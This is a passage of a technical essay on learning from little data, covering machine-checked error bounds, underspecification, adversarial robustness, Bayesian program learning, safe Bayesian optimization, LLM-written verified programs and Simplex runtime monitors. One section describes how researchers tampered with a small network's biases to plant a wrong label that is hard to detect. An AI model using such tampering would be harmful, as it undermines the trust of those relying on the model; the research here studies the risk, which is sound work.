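Coverage is also an average over inputs. Intervals that are right 90% of the time overall may be right much less often at night. Developers can calibrate separately for each condition, but this divides the data again. With 300 calibration images and ten combinations of weather and lighting, each combination has only about 30. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues mention the same difficulty in aircraft design, where engineers need error estimates for particular regions of the airframe but have little data for many of them.

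Like the other bounds, this one depends on where the data come from. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the coverage need not follow the Beta distribution if conditions change after calibration, or if the calibration images are successive frames from one drive.

### Checking the derivations by machine

A mistake in the derivation of a bound would undermine every certificate that relies on it, so researchers have begun to write such derivations in Lean and other proof checkers. In *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, Tassarotti, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) did this for one of the simplest classifiers, which compares a single number with a threshold. They found that the proof looks simple on paper but involves subtle questions about which events have a well-defined probability. In the same year, Bagnall and Stewart formalised a bound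 for neural networks whose weights come from a finite set.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, removed the restriction to finite sets. The Rademacher complexity R of a set of models measures how well some model in the set can match random plus and minus signs on the data. A set that can match any signs could fit any labels, so a good fit is weak evidence. For error rates, the theorem they checked states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of every model in the set differs from its error rate on the m examples by at most

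2R + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m)

The formal proof had to state technical conditions that textbooks often leave implicit, so it makes clearer when the theorem applies, but it doesn't tighten the bound. With 30 examples and 95% confidence, the square root alone is 0.45. Even if R were zero, a model with no errors on the 30 examples could still have a true error rate of up to 45%. Reducing the square root to 0.01 takes about 60,000 examples.

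Lean can also check proofs about what no learning algorithm can achieve. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) includes a lower limit on any learner's worst-case error, and Lean has checked the whole proof. Such formal proofs rule out mistakes in the mathematics, but they assume that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the inputs the system will receive in use. Whether that is true of a particular set of chest scans depends on how somebody collected them, which Lean can't check.

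## What a small data set leaves undecided

Developers can use a bound on the error rate to judge how far to trust a trained model. But a few examples also leave open which model training should produce, because many models fit them equally well and give different answers on other inputs.

### Three examples and 32 ways to continue

Suppose an emergency brake has three yes/no inputs: whether there is an obstacle 30 metres ahead, whether the car is going fast and whether the road is wet. That makes eight situations, and the developers have recorded the right response in three of them:

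| Obstacle | Fast | Wet | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | don't brake |
| yes | no | no | don't brake |
| yes | yes | no | brake |
| no | yes | no | none |
| no | no | yes | none |
| no | yes | yes | none |
| yes | no | yes | none |
| yes | yes | yes | none |

The correct label for each of the other five situations could be "brake" or "don't brake", so 2⁵ = 32 complete labelings agree with the examples. In one of them, the car brakes whenever it is going fast, even on an empty road. In another, it brakes only when it is going fast and approaching an obstacle. A network that learned either labeling would have zero loss on the examples.

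Each unrecorded situation is labeled "brake" in 16 of the 32 labelings and "don't brake" in the other 16. If all 32 are equally likely to be right, every learning algorithm will on average be right half the time in those situations. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for k possible answers. If all labelings are equally likely, any algorithm's expected error rate on unseen inputs is (k − 1)/k, or 90% when the possible answers are the ten digits.

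Real tasks are rarely so arbitrary. Almost all labelings of a large set of inputs look like random noise, and fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that a preference for labelings with short descriptions is enough to learn tasks that have short descriptions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning from three examples, but it does mean that anything a network gets right beyond them depends on a prior assumption. The developers make that assumption when they choose a layout and a training algorithm, even if they never write it down.

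A partial specification makes such an assumption explicit. Suppose the developers add two rules:

- If there is no obstacle, don't brake. This settles three of the open situations and reduces the 32 labelings to four. It also excludes the one that brakes whenever the car is fast.
- If braking is right on a dry road, it is right in the same situation on a wet one. This settles the case of a fast car, an obstacle and a wet road, and leaves two labelings.

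The rules remove 30 of the 32 labelings. The remaining two differ only for a slow car approaching an obstacle on a wet road, and somebody has to record or specify the answer for that case.

Rules can also spread mistakes. If an annotator had wrongly marked the slow car on the dry road as "brake", the second rule would extend that wrong label to the wet road and so decide the last open case. A learner without rules can also be misled by a wrong label. If it looks for a single input that matches all the labels, it picks "fast" when the labels are correct and "obstacle" when that one is wrong, which changes its answer in three of the five unrecorded situations.

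### Equal scores and different behaviour

Held-out examples rule out some candidates, but many can still pass. D'Amour et al. (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, more than a million labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights, among other things. The networks' accuracy on the test images was 75.9%, varying by only about 0.1 percentage points, but it varied much more on corrupted versions of the images. Networks that diagnose eye disease from retinal photographs also performed differently from one another when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

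ImageNet is a large data set, so scarcity didn't cause this, but networks trained on fewer examples can differ even on ordinary test data. In *A Constructive Approach for One-Shot Training of Neural Networks* (Daniel and Yeung, 2019), the comparison networks learned to recognise three species of iris from about 105 flowers. Over 20 runs, each with a new random choice of training flowers and new initial weights, their test accuracy averaged 73% to 77%, with a standard deviation of 19 to 24 percentage points. For handwritten digits, the standard deviation was 11 points with about 140 training images and 8 to 10 points with about 1,400. These runs changed the examples and the initial weights together, so they don't show how much of the variation came from each.

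A theorem in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) limits how many answers can depend on single examples when a method trains a model on every possible subset of the data and lets the models vote. The test leaves out each example in turn, applies the method to the rest, and checks its answer on the missing example. If some model in the class fits all the data, the method makes at most 60v mistakes in total, where v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For v = 1, this is at most 1% of 6,000 examples. With only 30 examples, the limit of 60 mistakes is larger than the data set, so the theorem does not rule out that every answer depends on whether its own example was in the training set.

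### "Correct" on the training examples

Daniel and Yeung call their own networks "correct by construction". They build them without adjusting weights step by step:

1. Draw a box around all the training data.
2. Cut the box in two along the axis that best separates the classes, and keep cutting until each box contains only one class or has reached a minimum size.
3. Give each empty box the class with which it shares the most boundary.
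4. Translate each box into units of a network. For a box in n dimensions, 2n units each check one side, and their sum is zero exactly when the input lies inside.

If no box reaches the minimum size first, the network classifies every training example correctly. Daniel and Yeung then tested it on the 30% of each data set that they had held out:

| Data set | Total examples | Constructed network | Ordinary network |
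|---|---|---|---|
| Iris species | 150 | 95–96% | 73–77% |
| Wine varieties | 178 | 87% | 82% |
| MNIST digits | 200 | 62% | 64% |
| MNIST digits | 2,000 | 76% | 75–79% |

The constructed networks were also more consistent, with standard deviations of 1.9 to 5 points. This consistency is an advantage when data is scarce, although Daniel and Yeung decided by eye when to stop training the ordinary networks. But a network that misreads 38% of new digits isn't correct in Dijkstra's sense. The construction guarantees only that the network agrees with the training labels, as does the spam detector that memorises its emails. How the network classifies other inputs depends on step 3, which is an assumption about how classes extend into regions without training data.

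In *Incorrect by Construction*, Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020) show what happens when someone maliciously chooses the guaranteed examples. They trained a small network on MNIST, then fixed its weights and used a solver to adjust the biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. The solver had to find biases within a permitted range that gave prescribed answers on 11 images, or prove that none existed. The network already classified ten of the images, one of each digit, correctly and had to keep doing so. It had to classify the eleventh, a 1, as a 7.

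After four hours, the solver found biases that guaranteed all 11 answers, including the wrong one. In tests with two such sets of images, average accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4% overall, and from 97.6% to 73.9% for the digit 1. A single planted label therefore made the network less accurate on many other images, though ordinary training with one wrong label might do much less harm. Papusha and colleagues say the changes to the biases were small enough to make tampering hard to detect. The solver's proof is sound whether the label is right or wrong, because the solver handles both in the same way.

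### Robustness can take more data than accuracy

A developer may hope to get around the shortage of labels by proving local robustness to small changes in the input. But learning a robust classifier can require far more examples than learning an accurate one, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for a simple source of data. In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

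x = yθ + noise

Here θ is an unknown list of d numbers whose squares add up to d. The noise in each feature is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

Take d = 10,000 and σ = 5, and let every entry of θ be +1 or −1. Even someone who knew θ could guess the label from a single feature only 58% of the time. But a learner with one labelled example can use yx as a template w and classify a new input by the sign of the sum

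w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

For an input with label +1, this sum averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so its sign is almost always right.

If an adversary can change each feature by up to ε = 0.5, the most damaging attack moves every feature against the sign of the matching template entry. This lowers the sum by 0.5 times the total size of the entries. Most of the template is noise and its entries average about 4 in size, so the attack lowers the sum by about 20,000 and makes it negative. If the learner averages ten labelled examples, much of the noise cancels and the entries average only 1.5. The attack then removes about 7,500 of the 10,000, and the classifier is wrong for fewer than 1% of inputs.

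In general, one example is enough for 99% accuracy as long as σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). When the noise is at this level, the number n of examples for a robust classifier satisfies

c₁ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c₂ε²√d

for constants c₁ and c₂. With 100 times as many features, a robust learner therefore needs roughly ten times as many examples, while an ordinary learner still needs one. Below the lower limit, every algorithm has an error rate close to 50% under attack, so a better network can't help.

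Knowledge of the task can reduce the number of examples that robust training needs. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a first step that rounds each feature to the nearer of the two cancels any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and robust training needed far fewer of them when Schmidt and colleagues added a similar thresholding layer to their networks. The layer made no difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A network trained to resist attacks on those photographs fitted the training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

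Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, connect this problem to the no-free-lunch theorem. In their construction for 1,000 examples, each input has 16 features that are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each of the 65,536 combinations. A seventeenth feature has the same sign as the label but is tiny. An ordinary classifier can read the label perfectly from this feature. An adversary can set it to zero, and the classifier then has to rely on the table, but 1,000 examples cover at most 1.5% of the table's entries. The learner can only guess the rest, so its average accuracy under attack is below 51%, even though the full table would be a perfectly robust classifier.

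### Unlabelled data and the position in 2026

Much of the extra data doesn't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, train a first classifier on the labelled examples, use it to label the unlabelled ones, and train a robust classifier on both. They prove that in the Gaussian model, robust accuracy then needs no more human labels than ordinary accuracy. The first classifier makes mistakes, but as long as it is clearly right more often than wrong, the average over many inputs still points towards θ. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that a single label is enough, given enough unlabelled examples.

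The method also worked on photographs. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled images and 500,000 unlabelled ones, Carmon and colleagues reached 62.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 55.4% for a leading method without the extra images. On a set of house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones added at most one percentage point. But the unlabelled data must be relevant. If only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant, the Gaussian model needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total. The method therefore suits a team with a hundred labelled road images and months of unlabelled video, but offers little to a team studying a disease for which only a hundred scans exist.

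In a result from September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that robustness needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result because it concerns how many examples are enough for every possible source of data. Linear classifiers with 10,000 features have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so guaranteeing 1% error for every source takes on the order of a million examples, with or without an adversary. Schmidt and colleagues chose a source so easy that ordinary learning needs only one example, which makes the extra examples needed for robustness visible. Neither result guarantees robustness from 30 examples.

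A weaker requirement can reduce the number of examples needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for some classes of model, learning to resist most of the possible changes to an input, instead of all of them, takes no more examples than ordinary learning.

In practice, robust image classifiers still need enormous amounts of data. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million artificially generated images and reached 74% accuracy under attack, but without a proof of its robustness. For networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, whose robustness can be proven, doubling the training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. At that rate, 20 more points would take 16 times as many images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*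 (2024) reports that people also misclassify many of the attacked images that the best networks get wrong, so some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable.

More data helps even less against larger changes, such as patterns laid over the picture or a different artistic style. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The share of successful attacks was only about 3 percentage points lower with ten times as much data. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected collections did better than others trained on far more images.

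### When the first examples come from the wrong place

The first data for a new application usually come from wherever they are easiest to collect, such as one hospital, one type of camera or one summer of test drives. All three examples for the emergency brake came from dry roads. If the developers record the remaining dry-road situation and then another thousand dry-road drives, they will have settled four of the eight situations, but the four wet-road situations can still be labeled in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A test set from the same drives can't reveal this gap, because it would contain no wet roads either.

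Such a gap can do harm even without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues' proof applies the same fixed change to every input in a class, and that change defeats every learning algorithm. A small systematic difference between the early data and later use could, in the worst case, do as much harm as a deliberate attack.

D'Amour et al. illustrate the problem with an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. At the beginning almost everyone can still catch it, so the number of infected people grows in proportion to e^((β − γ)t), and early case counts determine only the difference β − γ. If the difference is 0.2 per day, β could be 0.4 and γ 0.2, in which case the model predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak. But β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 fit the early counts equally well, and the predicted peak is then 30%. More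 precise counts from the first weeks wouldn't help to choose between these forecasts. Doctors could do so by measuring how long patients stay infectious, which gives γ and, together with the growth rate, β.

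## Readable programs and Bayesian models as alternatives

When several models fit the examples equally well, choosing between them requires knowledge from outside those examples. Brinkmann hoped to overcome the shortage of data with models that learn a concept from one or two examples and that people can read and check. He told Semiconductor Engineering about a recent paper in which probabilistic learning had outperformed existing methods, but didn't name it. His example of an algorithm that can draw a 9 in different ways closely matches Bayesian program learning (BPL), which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum introduced in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015).

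### Learning a character from one drawing

BPL represents a handwritten character as a short program for drawing it. To invent a new character, it makes three kinds of random choice:

1. How many strokes the character has, and how many smaller pen movements make up each stroke.
2. Which movements these are. They come from a library, and each movement affects which one is likely to follow.
3. Where each stroke starts: independently, or at the beginning, at the end or somewhere along an earlier stroke.

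The program for a 9, for instance, might draw a loop and then a straight stroke that starts where the loop ends. Each run varies the movements and starting points a little, as a human hand would, then distorts the whole character slightly and turns the strokes into pixels.

Learning reverses this process. Given a single image, a search algorithm looks for programs ψ that make the following product large:

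P(ψ) · P(image | ψ)

The first factor is the prior, the probability that BPL would generate this program. The second is the probability that the program would draw this image. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to the probability that this program produced the image. To test whether a second image shows the same character, BPL refits its best programs for the first image to the second, then calculates the probability of the second image given the first. In one example, the matching character scored −646 and two others scored −1,276 and −1,794. These are log probabilities, so gaps of several hundred mean the match was overwhelmingly more probable.

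Lake and colleagues tested BPL on Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. The task was to match one image of an unfamiliar character to the same character among 20 from its alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time, and people were wrong 4.5% of the time. The table shows the error rates of BPL and several neural networks. The last row is from a follow-up paper, *The Omniglot challenge*, for which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) retrained a later network on the original task.

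| Learner | Errors after training on 30 other alphabets | Errors after training on five |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% |
| BPL without learned variation between drawings | 11.0% | not tested |
| BPL with only one stroke per character | 14.0% | not tested |
| Siamese network, trained with extra altered images | 8.0% | not tested |
| Standard image network | 13.5% | 22.3–24.0% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 29.3–30.8% |

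Neural networks have since caught up on this task, though with more training data. One network had an error rate of 1.5% after training on distorted images and on four times as many characters, most of them rotated copies. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes deep learning as close to optimal on one-shot classification. The 2019 review, however, found that no new system had attempted all five Omniglot tasks, which also include drawing further examples of a character and inventing new characters.

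### Where the missing data went

BPL learns a new character from one image, but only after learning its prior from many others. The movement library, the usual number of strokes and the usual variation between drawings all came from 964 characters in 30 alphabets, together with recordings of how people had moved the pen. Even the smaller training sets had about 146 characters. Lake and colleagues also built in some knowledge by hand, such as the fact that characters consist of strokes. Most other systems that researchers describe as one-shot learners also depend on earlier training with many other examples.

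This is not a problem for reading a new alphabet, because characters everywhere consist of pen strokes. But a team with ten scans of a new disease would need a prior about scans, and to get one it would have to collect data on related diseases or write a good model of how a disease changes an image. Brinkmann's two-year-old is like BPL, having seen a great deal of the world before seeing a first cat.

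The readable program has one advantage, which is that a person can find what it lacks more easily than in a network's weights. According to Lake and colleagues, BPL has no concept of optional parts, such as the bar that some people draw through a 7. If it learns from a plain 7, its program has no bar, and a person reading the program can notice this and correct it. But that person must already know what a 7 may look like. The program also doesn't guarantee anything about new images. Even a 200-bit program that fits all its examples needs about 14,000 of them before the counting bound limits its error rate to 1%.

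### Safe exploration from a few measurements

Some Bayesian methods do give guarantees about untried inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to tune one setting, a, of a robot's controller without ever overheating the motor. Let h(a) be the margin by which the motor stays below its temperature limit, in units of 10 °C. The engineer can measure h(a) only by running the robot at that setting, and needs to know beforehand that the margin won't be negative.

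A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here it expresses the assumption that similar settings give similar margins, through the formula

k(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)²/2)

which is 1 when the two settings are equal and falls towards zero as they move apart. From the measurements so far, standard formulas give an estimate μ(a) and an uncertainty σ(a) for every setting. If the measurements contain no noise, the true margin lies in the interval

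μ(a) − B·σ(a) ≤ h(a) ≤ μ(a) + B·σ(a)

as long as the norm of h is at most B. The norm is a number that grows with the size of a function and with how abruptly it changes. The safe set consists of all settings for which the lower end of the interval is not negative.

Take B = 2, and suppose the engineer starts at a = 0 and measures a margin of 1, or 10 degrees. Then μ(a) is k(a, 0) and σ(a) is √(1 − k(a, 0)²), so the safe set runs from −0.47 to 0.47. The engineer tries 0.4, which lies inside it, and again measures 1. With both measurements, the safe set runs from −0.63 to 1.03. Two measurements are therefore enough to prove a whole range of settings safe, and by repeating the procedure the engineer can explore without ever choosing a setting outside the safe set. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, works this way. (With noisy measurements, the interval is wider and the guarantee holds with high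 probability.)

The proof assumes that B is at least the norm of h. If the norm is really 4, the first measurement could still be 1, and at a = 0.47 the motor could be 8 degrees over its limit. An engineer who assumed B = 4 from the start would have a safe set of only −0.25 to 0.25. *PACSBO* (2024) describes the same dilemma, in which too high a bound makes the algorithm overcautious and too low a bound may make it unsafe.

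Measurements can't confirm the bound on the function's norm. The smallest-norm function that passes through both measured points has a norm of about 1.02, so the data rule out any bound below 1.02. But functions with a norm of 4, or 400, also pass through both points. More measurements can only raise the lower limit.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that ordinary engineering knowledge can't supply the bound either, and concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice. It cites experiments in which a wrong bound led to significant safety violations. Its alternative uses a limit on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the margin can change. If the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of a, a noise-free margin of 1 proves that all settings within 0.5 are safe. Engineers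 can sometimes derive such a rate from physics. If they have to estimate it from measurements, the problem is circular, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out, because each measurement must already be safe.

Other researchers estimate the norm from the data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) considers a Lipschitz constant about as hard to estimate as the norm, and proves that its algorithm is safe when the norm is estimated from data. But no finite set of measurements can exclude an abrupt change between them, so any proof of this kind needs a further assumption about h.

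A developer can build a Lipschitz limit into a neural network, but the limit needed here applies to the motor, whose behaviour the developer can't choose, so the developer has to assume it. An expert on motors can dispute this assumption because it is explicit, which is harder to do with a neural network's assumptions about unseen inputs.

### Neural networks that learn from few examples

Brinkmann presented Bayesian learning as an alternative to neural networks, but some networks now imitate it. One is TabPFN, which is for small tables, such as a list of patients with their measurements and diagnoses. According to *When Does Small Data Work?* (2026), TabPFN's developers trained it on millions of synthetic data sets that they generated from random models of cause and effect. A user enters the labelled rows of a real table and a row whose label is missing, and the network predicts that label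 in a single pass, without changing its weights.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes the Bayesian interpretation of TabPFN. An ideal Bayesian learner would consider every way the table could have arisen, weight each by its prior probability and its fit to the rows, and average the predictions. TabPFN approximates this average, with the synthetic data sets it was trained on serving as its prior.

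The 2025 version of TabPFN was meant for tables of up to about 10,000 rows, and later versions can handle more. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) reports that such models often match or beat boosted decision trees, long the best method for tables, although their accuracy depends heavily on the number of examples. Given the emergency brake's three recorded situations, TabPFN would predict the other five at once. But all 32 labelings of those five fit the recorded data, so the predictions would depend on the synthetic data TabPFN was trained on. The paper on discrete choice warns that TabPFN may be biased on data whose structure its synthetic training data didn't cover, and *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) was still investigating when its predictions can be trusted.

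François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests come closer to measuring concept learning. Each puzzle in the first two versions has its own unknown rule for changing a small coloured grid. The solver sees two to six examples of the rule and has to apply it to a new grid. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the ARC Prize competition solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

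ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions or a stated goal. Solvers lose points for using more actions than a person, and a solver that uses ten times as many gets only 1% of the points for that level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that all leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the test described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a special adapter.

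Networks can sometimes learn this way without internet-scale pretraining. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC puzzles in a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Its developers adapted the layout to two-dimensional grids and trained it on altered copies of the examples. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 17% of ARC-AGI-2, so much of its ability seems specific to the kind of puzzle it trained on. There is weaker evidence that Opus 5 has the same limitation. Its gain over its predecessor was much smaller on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

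These results show that neural networks can learn a new concept from a few examples, which refutes Brinkmann if he meant that they can't. But he was answering a question about correctness by construction. A solver that gets 91.25% of puzzles right fails on about one in eleven, and it doesn't prove its answers correct. It can check a proposed rule against the examples and detect any contradiction, but several rules may fit all the examples and still give different answers for the new grid.

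Pretraining improves the statistical guarantee a little. If a pretrained network is good enough without learning from a team's 30 examples, and none of those examples was in its pretraining data, the team can use all 30 for testing instead of keeping ten for training. This lowers the best possible bound on the error rate from 13.9% to 9.5%.

### Programs that come with a proof

Neural networks can also produce guarantees by writing programs. *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into three parts: the code, the specification and the proof. A language model can propose all three, and a separate checker, such as Lean, accepts or rejects the proof.

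*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A language model writes a program and hints for its proof, Dafny reports which steps it couldn't prove, and the model revises its work, up to 20 times. On DafnyBench, which supplies the program and specification but not the hints, the system completed 92.7% of 782 proofs. It solved 56.4% of 250 competition problems for which it also had to write the program, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. It solved 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones. These figures date from June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

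Large proofs have also become much easier to produce. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls that experts had to write about 165,000 lines of proof for the operating-system kernel seL4, which has 8,700 lines of code. He considers the leading models of late 2025 a step change. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. A prover from the company Axiom Math ranks first on Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems, with 264 solved.

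Not every program is easy to verify yet, since Breen and colleagues' system failed on nearly three quarters of the hard competition problems. But the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that length alone no longer means a proof must take a team of experts years. Mathematicians had also agreed long before on what that theorem says, whereas the developer of a new application usually has to write the statement to be proved first.

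### Readable, verified and wrong

The following Dafny program is supposed to return the larger of two numbers that are not negative. The line that begins with "requires" is the precondition, and the one that begins with "ensures" is the postcondition:

```
method Larger(x: int, y: int) returns (m: int)
  requires x >= 0 && y >= 0
  ensures m >= x && m >= y
{
  m := x + y;
}
```

This program is easy to read, and Dafny can verify it because adding a nonnegative number never makes a sum smaller. But for 2 and 5 it returns 7. The postcondition allows this because it lacks the first clause of Dijkstra's version, m = x or m = y. Dafny would reject the program if that clause were added.

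A few examples might not reveal the mistake. If the developer has only (0, 5) with the answer 5, (7, 0) with 7 and (0, 4) with 4, the program fits all three. It is also very short, so a learner that prefers short programs could easily choose it. To catch the mistake, a reader has to know what the answer should be, and verification requires somebody to have written that down.

Such gaps are common in practice. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's answers to a standard set of programming tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. For those programs, Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answers were right. Their own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Even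 so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Translation errors could explain some of these failures, but specifications that permit wrong answers are another obvious possible cause.

Breen and colleagues used more carefully checked specifications, and their results show a different gap. Of 127 verified programs for the easy and medium problems, only 38 passed the original tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, which the specifications didn't limit, but none gave a wrong answer.

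### The specification as the obstacle

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured separately what a specification contributes. They took 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with a known correct fix, and prepared a formal specification for each. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to solve the problems with different kinds of help. Ranges in the table cover three proof tools.

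| What the model had besides the problem report | Problems solved, according to hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with the model writing its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The place in the code that needed fixing | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Access to a verifier made almost no difference when the model had to write its own specification. Giving the model a correct specification raised the success rate by about ten percentage points, and only about three of those points can come from revealing where the mistake was. The hidden tests also missed many of the unaided model's errors. When auditors searched for inputs on which its fix and the correct one behaved differently, the share of problems counted as solved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%.

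In a separate experiment, the model had to write specifications without fixing anything. Only 56% passed an audit, and the others usually failed because they covered just part of what the report asked for. The auditors were language models, so the exact percentage is uncertain. But the pattern fits the small program above, whose specification is true of the right answer but leaves out a requirement.

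Donaldson points out that a proof checker can't detect such an omission. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) adds that even human experts may overlook subtle errors in a specification. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) concludes that AI has changed how much effort it takes to produce candidate proofs but not, by itself, how much it takes to trust them.

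If developers can write down what a component should do, as with avoiding collisions or finding the larger of two numbers, a language model may be able to write a program and prove it correct. The developers then need no training data, and the finished product may not need a neural network. If they can't write it down, as with recognizing pedestrians or a new disease, making proofs easier hardly helps. *AuXSpec* (2026) addresses how to translate problem descriptions into formal specifications and when such a translation is faithful, but developers who have only a hundred labelled scans have no full description to translate.

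### The forecast of two or three years

Brinkmann expected real applications of concept learning by 2020 or 2021. In their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues found that most of the progress on Omniglot had been in classification, much of it by neural networks, and that machines were still far from learning concepts as people do. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) covers later work in this tradition, including a system that learned from 546 examples of concepts and their programs and lets robots understand concepts from schematic drawings. These are research demonstrations, so Brinkmann's forecast was too optimistic about readable, Bayesian concept learners.

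Bayesian prediction from small tables has reached practical problems through TabPFN, a neural network that appeared in 2022. Researchers have since tried it on tasks such as mapping the soil of individual fields, in *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025), and classifying the state of crowds at Mecca. TabPFN makes good use of a few examples, but it is no easier to read than other neural networks.

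Language models now write compact code that people can read and a machine can verify, about five years later than Brinkmann expected and for tasks that somebody can specify. He was right that readable programs would make verification easier, but wrong to look for them only outside neural networks, since language models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. His example was recognising a cat from one or two pictures, and none of these systems can turn those pictures into a short program with a proof that it recognises cats.

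## Assuring a system whose learned component had little data

Developers may want to use a network even when they cannot fully specify its task or collect enough examples to show that it is accurate. They can then try to make the surrounding system safe even when the network is wrong. This works if a simpler mechanism can recognise a dangerous output in time and replace it with a safer one.

### A fallback that can always take over

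In runtime assurance, a monitor checks a component during use and switches to a trusted fallback when a safety condition is about to fail. The Simplex design is an established version in which the monitor switches between an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, and a fallback controller that engineers have verified.

Suppose a network drives a warehouse vehicle towards a wall. The fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so from a speed of v metres per second it needs v²/10 metres to stop. The safe envelope is the set of states in which the distance d to the wall is at least that long. The monitor checks the state ten times a second, and the motor can add at most 0.3 metres per second between checks. The monitor lets the network act only if

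d ≥ 0.1v + 0.015 + (v + 0.3)²/10

The first two terms together give the farthest the vehicle could travel before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the highest speed it could reach by then. At 10 metres per second, the fallback takes over when the wall is less than 11.62 metres away.

The proof is by induction on the checks. If the vehicle is inside the envelope at one check and the condition holds, it will still be inside at the next, whatever the network does. If the condition fails, the fallback brakes, which also keeps the vehicle inside. The network's weights don't appear in this proof, so it applies even to a network trained on ten examples. For more complicated machines, engineers can compute the envelope in advance by working out which states the machine can reach, then let a learning algorithm tune the controller within it.

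But the proof depends on the brakes and on the measurement of d. On a wet floor, the vehicle might brake at only 4 metres per second squared. It would then need 12.5 metres to stop and would hit the wall, even though the monitor had worked as designed. If a sensor overstated the distance by two metres, the monitor would still let the network act at a true distance of 9.7 metres, when it would already be too late to stop.

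If a second neural network estimates the distance from camera images, an error in that network can make the whole arrangement fail. Engineers can enlarge the margin to allow for errors up to a stated size, as in a perception contract, but they need data to show that the errors stay within that size.

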